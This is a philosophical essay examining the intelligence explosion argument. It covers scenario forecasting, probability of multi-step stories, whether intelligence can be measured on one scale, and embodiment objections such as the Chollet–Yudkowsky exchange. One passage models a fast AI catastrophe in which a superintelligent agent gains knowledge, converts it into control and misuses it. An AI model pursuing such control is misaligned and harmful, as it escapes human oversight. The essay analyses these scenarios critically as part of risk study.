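Isaac Newton illustrated why the moon stays up by imagining a cannon on a high mountain that fires balls faster and faster. Each ball lands further away, until one falls towards the Earth at the same rate as the ground curves away beneath it, and so goes into orbit. The illustration is easy to understand, but readers could trust it because Newton also had laws of motion and gravity from which he could calculate the moon's path. Good's description of machines improving machines is nearly as clear, and it identifies a mechanism that could operate. In 1965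 Good had no equivalent of Newton's calculations, so readers could learn how an explosion would work but not how strong the mechanism was.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of a scenario, because the scenario has to be compared with its alternatives. A story in which machines improve explosively may be just as coherent and easy to follow as one in which they improve for a while and then slow down. To choose between them, we need evidence about the world, such as how much research effort each improvement takes. A third story, in which progress continues at today's pace, also deserves some probability, even though it is less dramatic.

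### When the "if" disappears

Nordmann mainly objects to how people treat such stories in public debate. Writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he described a habit he called the "if and then" syndrome. Someone begins a sentence with a conditional about a merely possible technology, and by the end the technology seems to be on its way and the only remaining question is how to manage it.

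One of his examples concerns immortality. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some advocates, he argued, move from this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder. It is easy to make the same leap with an intelligence explosion. "If machines could design much better machines, an explosion might follow" becomes "Who should be in charge when the explosion comes?" The second question may be worth asking, but an audience can discuss it at length without noticing that nobody has argued that the explosion will come.

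Nordmann also criticised people who replace the "if" with a trend. According to the minutes of one workshop, patients with brain implants could send 2 bits of information a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, research groups at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was therefore too optimistic about the date, but not ridiculous. Nordmann was right that two data points were a poor reason to believe it, though poorly supported forecasts are sometimes fairly accurate.

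Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom has held up less well. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann objected that Bostrom treated uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and called the prospect incredible. Twenty years later, Bostrom's open mind looks much wiser than Nordmann's disbelief, and Bostrom had only asked readers to consider the possibility. Still, Nordmann's logical point is correct. If we can't rule something out, we know little more than that its probability is above zero.

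Nordmann had called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008, arguing that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, people should direct their attention where it would do the most to protect or promote what is valuable, and that can include an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. Müller similarly argues that the singularity is worth discussing even if it is improbable.

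I find this convincing as a defence of discussing the subject. But Roache deliberately set aside Nordmann's other complaint, that "if and then" reasoning makes scenarios seem more probable than they are. Her argument makes that complaint more pressing, because anyone who weighs an outcome by its importance and its probability needs an estimate of the probability that isn't inflated. Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technology as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would call the result exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

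Philosophers of science also disagree about when scientists may speculate. Peter Achinstein thinks we can judge a speculation before anyone tests it, by asking what it is for and what reasons support it. He rejects both the rule that scientists should never speculate and the rule that they may speculate freely as long as they test the results later. His examples of good speculation include Maxwell's work on gases, which assumed that gases consist of tiny moving particles that nobody could then observe. Maxwell gave independent reasons for the assumption, calculated its consequences, and admitted what the theory still failed to explain.

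Adrian Currie argues that philosophers have focused too much on how little evidence a speculative hypothesis has and too little on what it does. A conjecture with hardly any support can be productive if it suggests new things to look for or connects scattered findings, especially in fields where evidence is hard to get. A conjecture that leads to no further work is idle, and one that people treat as established can do damage.

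Good's paragraph does badly by Achinstein's standard because it gives no independent reason to expect large, quick gains. Chalmers does better because he states his premises and names diminishing returns as a serious obstacle. Both have been productive by Currie's standard. Economists have built models of the feedback loop and researchers have begun to measure it, which they might not have done if nobody had proposed an explosion. But the amount of research an idea inspires does not show how likely it is to be true.

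### Long stories and many routes

Scenarios about advanced AI have become much more detailed than Good's. *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion almost month by month, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book includes a story about a fictional AI. Detail helps a thought experiment. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained that many thought experiments leave out the background conditions, so nobody can say what would really happen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that relevant detail makes them better. In a forecast, though, each added detail is another thing that could turn out to be wrong.

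Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. A reader who agrees that each step is likely may mistakenly feel that the whole story is likely too.

Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. This can't be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

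However, this objection is easy to overdo. The steps of a real scenario are rarely independent, so each step should be given its probability *assuming the earlier steps have happened*. If that is 95 per cent for each of the ten steps, the whole scenario has about a 60 per cent chance. A sceptic can make almost anything look improbable, even getting to work tomorrow, by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a moderate probability.

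People who argue that AI is dangerous have a better reply: many routes may lead to the same outcome. Kaj Sotala has argued that scenarios of AI catastrophe are *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several sequences would be enough. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had earlier drawn up a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. If five independent routes each have an 11 per cent chance of leading to an outcome, the chance that at least one does is more than 40 per cent. A critic who shows that one scenario is unlikely has therefore shown very little about how likely the outcome is.

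Real scenarios usually combine steps that must all happen with steps that have alternatives. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives an example for a catastrophe that takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. A superintelligent agent must exist, and it must either already know enough to cause the catastrophe or be able to learn enough quickly. It must then turn that knowledge into control quickly, that control must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the agent must misuse it quickly. Only the knowledge requirement can be met in two ways.

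Suppose, using my own illustrative numbers, that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of already knowing enough and, if it doesn't, a 40 per cent chance of learning fast enough. It then has a 70 per cent chance of having the knowledge in time. If each of the other four conditions has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole sequence is about 29 per cent. Without the option of learning quickly, it would be about 20 per cent. Adding more routes to knowledge could not raise it above 41 per cent, because the other four conditions would still have to hold.

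The intelligence explosion has a bottleneck of this kind. People might build a machine that surpasses them through machine learning, brain emulation or some other method, so such a machine is more likely to arrive than to arrive by any particular route. But for an explosion to follow, its successors must keep improving by enough and quickly enough. Additional routes to the first machine, or to catastrophe, don't make that condition more probable. Swoboda and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which malicious people use AI to help them make biological or chemical weapons, which could happen without an explosion.

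## Whether intelligence must be a single measurable quantity

The condition that each machine's successors improve by "enough" implies that some quantity is increasing. Good and Chalmers both called this quantity intelligence, and critics object that this is reductive.

Some critics object that the intelligence explosion argument reduces intelligence to a single number. Others object that it reduces intelligence to solving problems inside one brain or computer, and leaves out the bodies, tools and institutions that people think with. The two objections are independent. Intelligence spread across many people and tools might still be measurable as a single number, as a country's economic output is, and a single brain might have a dozen abilities that nobody can sensibly add together.

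The first objection is to the *single-quantity view*, which holds that we can rank minds of all kinds on one scale of intelligence. This view fails if there is no correct ranking, or if there is one but no sensible way to say how far apart two minds are.

### The case against one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the single-quantity view the "linear model" of intelligence. By "linear" they mean that minds can be ordered along a line, not that progress is steady. They point out that a graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis. If minds can't be ordered from less to more intelligent, intelligence can't be the quantity that grows exponentially.

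Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin with the human level, which most forecasts treat as a fixed mark on the scale. People keep moving it. Mastery of chess seemed to be a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then people decided that it proved rather little. The mark is also vague, because machines are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, with no agreed way to balance the two. Finally, it is anthropocentric. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard. People learn languages easily but have tiny working memories and struggle with abstract logic, so a test based on what people do well will favor people.

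We could try to avoid these problems by listing every kind of mental task, giving each a weight, and adding up the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such a model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another model, about as plausible, would always give a very different answer. It is easy to see how this happens with two imaginary systems and three tasks, each marked out of 100:

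| | Programming | Understanding a visual scene | Negotiating | Average, equal weights | Average, programming counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 |
| System B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63.3 | 60 |

B is more intelligent if the tasks count equally, but A is more intelligent if programming counts for half and the other tasks for a quarter each. Neither set of weights is wrong. The weights also affect the size of an improvement. If A's programming score rises to 99 and nothing else changes, A improves by 5 per cent with equal weights and by 6.7 per cent when programming counts for half.

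The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier, popular version of this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. Kelly asked readers to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence. He argued that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking, since a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns and a person can't. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

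That conclusion goes too far, because we can rank some systems without a single scale. Suppose a third system scores 95, 85 and 65 on the three tasks. It beats both A and B at all three, so it comes out ahead however we weight the tasks, as long as each one counts for something. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at *every* intellectual activity, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is nearly the same. Neither definition requires a single scale, because we can compare the machine with people one task at a time.

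Kelly expected that no single machine would do everything better than people do, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently from AI. These predictions may be right, but they do not follow from the difficulty of choosing how much weight to give each ability. A machine's abilities could be very uneven, and even the weakest could still exceed the human equivalent.

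### The general factor in human test scores

The single-quantity view would be stronger if one underlying ability explained performance on many kinds of task. There is some evidence of this in people. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. A *general factor*, or *g*, summarises this pattern in one number. It typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people across a broad set of tests. Chalmers notes that many researchers believe *g* lies at the core of cognitive ability.

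People who do well on one mental test do tend to do well on others, but the cause is less certain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that *g*, the general factor derived from these correlations, is an artefact of the method. If people have hundreds of independent abilities and each test draws on a large random selection of them, any two tests will share some abilities. Their scores will therefore be correlated, and a general factor will appear even though no general ability exists. The psychologist Howard Gardner went further and argued that people have several distinct intelligences.

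The intelligence explosion argument has a more serious problem with *g*, which would remain even if Shalizi and Gardner were both wrong. The general factor describes how people differ, and people all have brains of the same basic design. People who are good at arithmetic tend to do well on other tests, but a pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic and can't do anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about language models, which can beat the average person on IQ tests. Such a score may indicate a broader set of abilities in a person, but we would need separate evidence that it indicates the same abilities in a machine.

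IQ scores also rank people rather than measure an amount of intelligence. Test designers set the average at 100 and choose the spread so that about 98 per cent of people score below 130. A score of 130 therefore does not mean that a person is 30 per cent more intelligent than average.

### What "10 per cent more intelligent" assumes

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. The following kinds matter for the intelligence explosion:

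- An **ordinal** scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. The winner may have won by a second or an hour.
- An **interval** scale also gives meaningful differences, like temperature in degrees Celsius. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but zero is only the point at which water freezes.
- A **ratio** scale also has a true zero, like length. Four metres is twice as long as two metres, and it would still be twice as long in feet.

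Percentage changes make sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity being measured. If a room warms from 20 to 22 degrees Celsius, the reading rises by 10 per cent in Celsius, about 5 per cent in Fahrenheit (from 68 to 71.6) and 0.7 per cent in kelvins. Only the last figure is a meaningful percentage change in the room's temperature, because the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero.

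The claim that one machine is "10 per cent more intelligent" than another needs a ratio scale. So does the claim that intelligence grows exponentially, which means that it rises by the same percentage in each equal period. A ranking can't support either claim. If four machines are each more intelligent than the one before, we can score them 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 1, 10, 11 and 11.5. All three sets of scores preserve the ranking, but the first shows steady progress, the second exponential growth, and the third a large jump followed by shrinking gains.

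Chalmers conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. In his earlier example of a chain of machines, people scored 100 and the forty-ninth machine scored more than 10,000. If we replace each score with its logarithm, people score 2 and the forty-ninth machine scores about 4. The machines are the same, but superintelligence is now about twice the human level instead of a hundred times, and the percentage gains shrink from one generation to the next.

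His solution was to allow only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. This rules out some absurd scales, but intuition is far too imprecise to choose among the rest. Most people would rank a mouse below a chimpanzee and a chimpanzee below Einstein, but few have any intuition about whether Einstein was twice or two hundred times as intelligent as the chimpanzee.

Rescaling can also make steady improvement look like an explosion. Hutter imagined a chess program that improves steadily towards perfect play, which counts as an intelligence of 1. If we instead measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, then 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.99 becomes 100. The new score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter considered this a mathematical singularity but probably not a real intelligence explosion, since the program is only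 getting slightly better at chess. But he noted that a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins, so a small gain on the original scale could still have large effects.

### A formula for intelligence

The most ambitious attempt at a universal scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a formula:

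Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One example is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.
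- **E** is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra digit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 digits has a weight of about one in a thousand and one that needs 20 digits has a weight of about one in a million.
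- **Υ(π)** is the agent's intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

The formula gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats them would score higher. But nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

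Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments. They justified this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, it leads us to expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because a preference for simple explanations doesn't imply that success in simple environments should count for more, and many of the problems people most want to solve are complicated.

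The choice of reference machine is also a problem. Reference machines are rather like programming languages, and a task that takes three lines in one may take fifty in another. Legg and Hutter reply that complexity is nearly independent of this choice, because a translation program of fixed length can convert any program between machines. But a fixed difference in length becomes a fixed multiple in the weights, so if the translation program is 20 binary digits long, changing the machine can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

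Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's intelligence score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. In one of their examples, the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent that begins with the right action then scores more than 0.999, and one that begins with the wrong action scores less than 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. Similarly, AIXI, the hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost 0 on another, and an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as possible.

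Hutter described the measure as unbiased and objective in 2012, but in 2015 he and Leike called it "entirely subjective". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how AI agents learn alongside one another, also accepts that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen.

A defender can fairly object that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one. We could insist on machines whose programs can be translated into those of some standard machine with little added length, but then we would have to choose the standard. The proof therefore supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that the weights are a choice. It doesn't show that sensible choices would always lead to different rankings, and a person might well score higher than a mouse under all of them.

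### Why one graph is straight and another curves upwards

People who track AI progress have to measure something, and two measures appear often in debates about the intelligence explosion.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and find the values that best fit the known results. In a simple version of the scale, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, one that is one unit better scores 73 per cent, and one that is two units better scores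 88 per cent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

This produces an interval scale. If we add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted results stay the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. A model that scores 165 on the index is therefore not 10 per cent more capable than one that scores 150.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may finish much faster. In 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale had risen in a straight line.

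These results are consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 10 points on the index go with a doubling of the time horizon:

| Year | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 110 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 120 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 130 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 140 | 16 hours |

Plotting the same five models would give a straight line for the index and a sharp upward curve for the time horizon, neither of which is the true shape of growth in intelligence.

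A model with a 16-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with an 8-hour horizon, even though hours form a ratio scale. Similarly, someone who can walk for eight hours isn't necessarily twice as fit as someone who can walk for four. The time horizon could even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a model became reliable enough to finish at least half of the tasks at every length, no task length would mark its limit, although its underlying ability would have improved by only a finite amount.

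Kelly came across the same puzzle when he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was becoming exponentially more intelligent. Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion. The index has since risen much as Kurzweil described. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate in which a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points. We can't judge from the index alone whether 15 points is a small gain or an enormous one, because that depends on what models can do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

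Still, the index is not arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave their method no information about dates or computing power, so the steady trend is a real discovery. It suggests that one number can describe much of the progress in models that companies build in similar ways, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might lead us to doubt. But people chose the benchmarks, and we can learn little from the index about abilities that the benchmarks leave out.

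### An explosion in some other capacity

Chalmers anticipated the objection that intelligence is not one thing, and replied that his argument doesn't need intelligence at all. It needs only the following:

1. There is some capacity, which he calls *G*, such that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with *G*.
2. People can create a system that has more *G* than they do.
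3. Large enough increases in *G* bring increases in some other capacity, *H*, that people care about.

*G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning. If the three assumptions hold and nothing intervenes, *G* will explode and *H* will increase with it. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, agrees that it doesn't matter whether a general capacity called intelligence exists.

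A good answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a system can have a very strange set of abilities, with no overall level of intelligence, and still be good at building systems that are better at building systems. Their argument even gives a reason for concern. They discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. If *G* is skill at AI research, an explosion could begin while machines are still clearly worse than people at many other things.

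The reply doesn't remove the problem of scales. Chalmers defines "proportionately" by ratios, so if one system has twice as much *G* as another, it must be able to create a system with at least twice as much *G* as the other can create. If we can only rank systems by programming ability, "twice as much" has no meaning. The third assumption is less demanding, since it requires only that enough *G* will produce any given level of *H*. But it fails for any *H* with a ceiling, such as skill at noughts and crosses, where no amount of programming ability will produce a player who can beat perfect play.

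The best solution is to choose a *G* that has natural units. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency. They measure it by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and half as much computing power is half as much on any scale. By one such measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Capability is only an intermediate step, so its scale cancels out. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises measured capability by 6 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability adds 0.1 per cent to effective research effort. The improvement then adds about 0.6 per cent to research effort. If we instead measure capability by the square root of the same scores, the two figures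 become 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent, and the result is still about 0.6 per cent. We therefore don't have to agree on how to measure intelligence before asking whether the loop is strong enough to speed itself up. The answer still depends on whether returns diminish, as it did for Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

### From AI research to power in general

The link between *G* and *H* is harder to establish. People worry about an intelligence explosion mainly because they expect it to affect science, weapons, politics and the economy, and an explosion in skill at AI research alone might affect these much less. If intelligence is a single quantity, the link seems automatic, because a more intelligent machine would be better at everything that intelligence is good for. Without that assumption, someone has to show that each of the machine's other relevant abilities will also improve.

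Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which contribute to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI became useful elsewhere only slowly, perhaps because there was too little data on other kinds of work. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to bring faster progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier subjects.

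Chalmers gives two reasons for optimism that skill at AI research is linked to other capacities. First, the capacities need to go together only in some type of system that people or machines can build, not in every possible mind. Second, a system that is good at AI research doesn't need the other capacities itself, as long as it can create systems that have them. For example, it might have no talent for diplomacy but still be able to train a system that excels at it. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities will be linked in this way to make an explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the connection an open question.

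The second reason is stronger. To train a better diplomat, a system needs to tell which of two diplomats is better. It can often test code in seconds, but finding out whether a treaty has kept the peace may take years. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way narrow progress could still become broad. A system trying only to improve its benchmark results might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms could then pick up skills for which data is scarce.

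A system can have very broad abilities and still lack power. The Philosophical Disquisitions post defines power as the capacity to act in the real world, and treats the relationship between power and intelligence as more important than whether intelligence is one thing. A system could be excellent at planning but have no money, equipment or people willing to carry out its plans.

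## Whether intelligence can be separated from bodies, tools and societies

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. A system that plans well but has no money, equipment or helpers is short of techne. A surgeon today can cure appendicitis and a surgeon in 1500 couldn't, because today's surgeon has anaesthetics, antibiotics and training based on other people's discoveries, not because she has a better brain.

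Jebari and Lundborg point out that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. This is a problem for Good's argument, because if people became far better at designing machines without becoming much more intelligent, most of the improvement came from something other than their brains. A machine slightly more intelligent than us but with none of our tools might be no better at design than a clever person in 1500.

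An AI system in a laboratory starts with the laboratory's computers and software, and with much of what people have written. The distinction between intelligence and its tools therefore matters less for the first system than for its successors. If each generation needs better equipment as well as a better mind, improving the mind alone won't be enough to produce the next one.

Jebari and Lundborg also argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake human techne in a prolonged transition and not an explosion. The idea seems to be that a machine would pass the least capable people long before the most capable. But a wide range takes a long time to cross only if the machine moves slowly. Human skill at the board game Go ranges from beginners to world champions, and in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero passed all of them within three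 days of starting to teach itself. (Finding out how to build such a program took people decades.)

*When Machines Improve Machines*, by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, makes a similar case from the history of engineering. Human ingenuity is only one component of the system that designs new machines. Computers already do calculations that no person could, and this has produced continued growth without an abrupt explosion. That is good evidence about systems in which people still do some of the work, but weaker evidence about what would happen if machines took over the remaining human tasks, since those tasks may set the pace of growth.

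### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, gave the best-known version of this objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so improving the brain alone can't make anyone arbitrarily intelligent. In his view, civilisation as a whole improves intelligence, and AI will be one more contribution to that process. Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

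Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across *all possible* problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, and that they have patterns. For example, if a coin may be biased, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of another head after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, neither this rule nor any other way of learning would help, but in our world the rule can learn any fixed bias. A person is more general still, and can also notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails repeating. Yudkowsky is right about this, and the theorem is no obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

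Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky thought this might be true of the part of the brain that controls movement, but expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. People have also walked on the Moon, although they did not evolve to do so.

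Chollet argued that intelligence depends on culture, citing children who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that there was no evolutionary pressure to store in the genes what every child's surroundings supply. Such cases show that children need culture, but not how much information they get from it or how long a machine would need to absorb it. Language models have since strengthened Yudkowsky's point, because they take in an enormous amount of culture as text during a few months of training.

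Chollet argued that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we can infer little from his limits about a machine that much larger or faster. By Chollet's reasoning, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would imply that no human could reach the Moon.

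Comparing chimpanzees with humans is a good answer to anyone who thinks human genius marks an upper limit. But the comparison also supports Chollet's argument, because people had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. Building one took both the human brain and what people had accumulated since.

Chollet argued that building a superhuman AI would take a civilisation rather than an individual, so no individual AI could build a better one. Yudkowsky pointed out that human civilisation had also put a great deal of effort into Go, and a single program surpassed the result in three days. He added that people combine their brains badly, partly because speech is slow. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four strong players.

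Neither example settles the matter. AlphaGo Zero could play as many games against itself as it needed because the rules of Go are complete and a computer can apply them instantly. But to find out whether a new AI design works, someone has to train it. Kasparov's skill came partly from studying generations of other people's games.

Chollet claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the general claim, although the economy is the kind of civilisation-wide system that Chollet had in mind. Chollet had a better case with science, which he thought progresses at a steady rate even as the effort put into it grows. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracies, and did not expect a single unified agent to be slowed in the same way.

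In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real, but he thinks it is typically not explosive because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to find ways around most bottlenecks, but not all. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster.

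Suppose research consists only of thinking and waiting for experiments, one after the other. The guessed fiftyfold gain would then mean that thinking now takes about 98 per cent of the time and waiting 2 per cent. After the speed-up, waiting would take about 95 per cent. Research would go much faster, as Yudkowsky says, but speeding up thinking further would then achieve almost nothing, as Chollet says.

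### Understanding and embodiment

Two older objections to AI are often mentioned together, but they affect the intelligence explosion argument very differently. One comes from John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man locked in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

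Even if Searle is right, the people outside still get their answers. If they asked for a better computer chip, and the rules were good enough, they would get a design for one. Machines could likewise keep designing better machines even if none of them understood anything. Searle's objection therefore doesn't defeat an argument that measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, as Chalmers's does.

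The other objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on practical know-how. He thought that people acquire this know-how by having bodies and living among other people, and that nobody can write it down as a set of rules. A machine without it would fail at some tasks, and the failures would show in its behaviour. If those tasks included designing better machines, there would be no explosion.

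Chalmers replies that Dreyfus is criticizing machines that manipulate symbols by following rules, and that an AI doesn't have to work that way. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a different kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. Engineers have since built AI from artificial networks of this kind, and it works far better than hand-written rules did. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the AI of his day, but this did little to weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion.

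His point about bodies is harder to answer, and other philosophers have developed it into "4E" views of the mind (embodied, embedded, enactive and extended). On these views, thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* explains that even the ability to imagine complicated geometry grew out of a basic bodily grasp of orientation and gesture. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen uses such a view against Chalmers. He argues that intelligence can't arise in a closed system because it needs a rich exchange with the world through senses and movement. He thinks superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

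The objection that intelligence depends on interaction with the world would be strong if anyone were trying to build a closed system. But AI agents run programs, read the results and try again, which is a narrow form of interaction. It is also unclear what counts as embodiment. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment means continually negotiating a body's function, design and integrity, rather than having a body or moving it. On that definition, a program that can't move could be more embodied than a robot that walks. A system that redesigns itself might qualify rather well, and embodiment would then no longer be a reason to doubt that machines could improve themselves.

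### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to what people infer from an intelligence explosion. They reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. A system can have any goal, however intelligent it is.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival.

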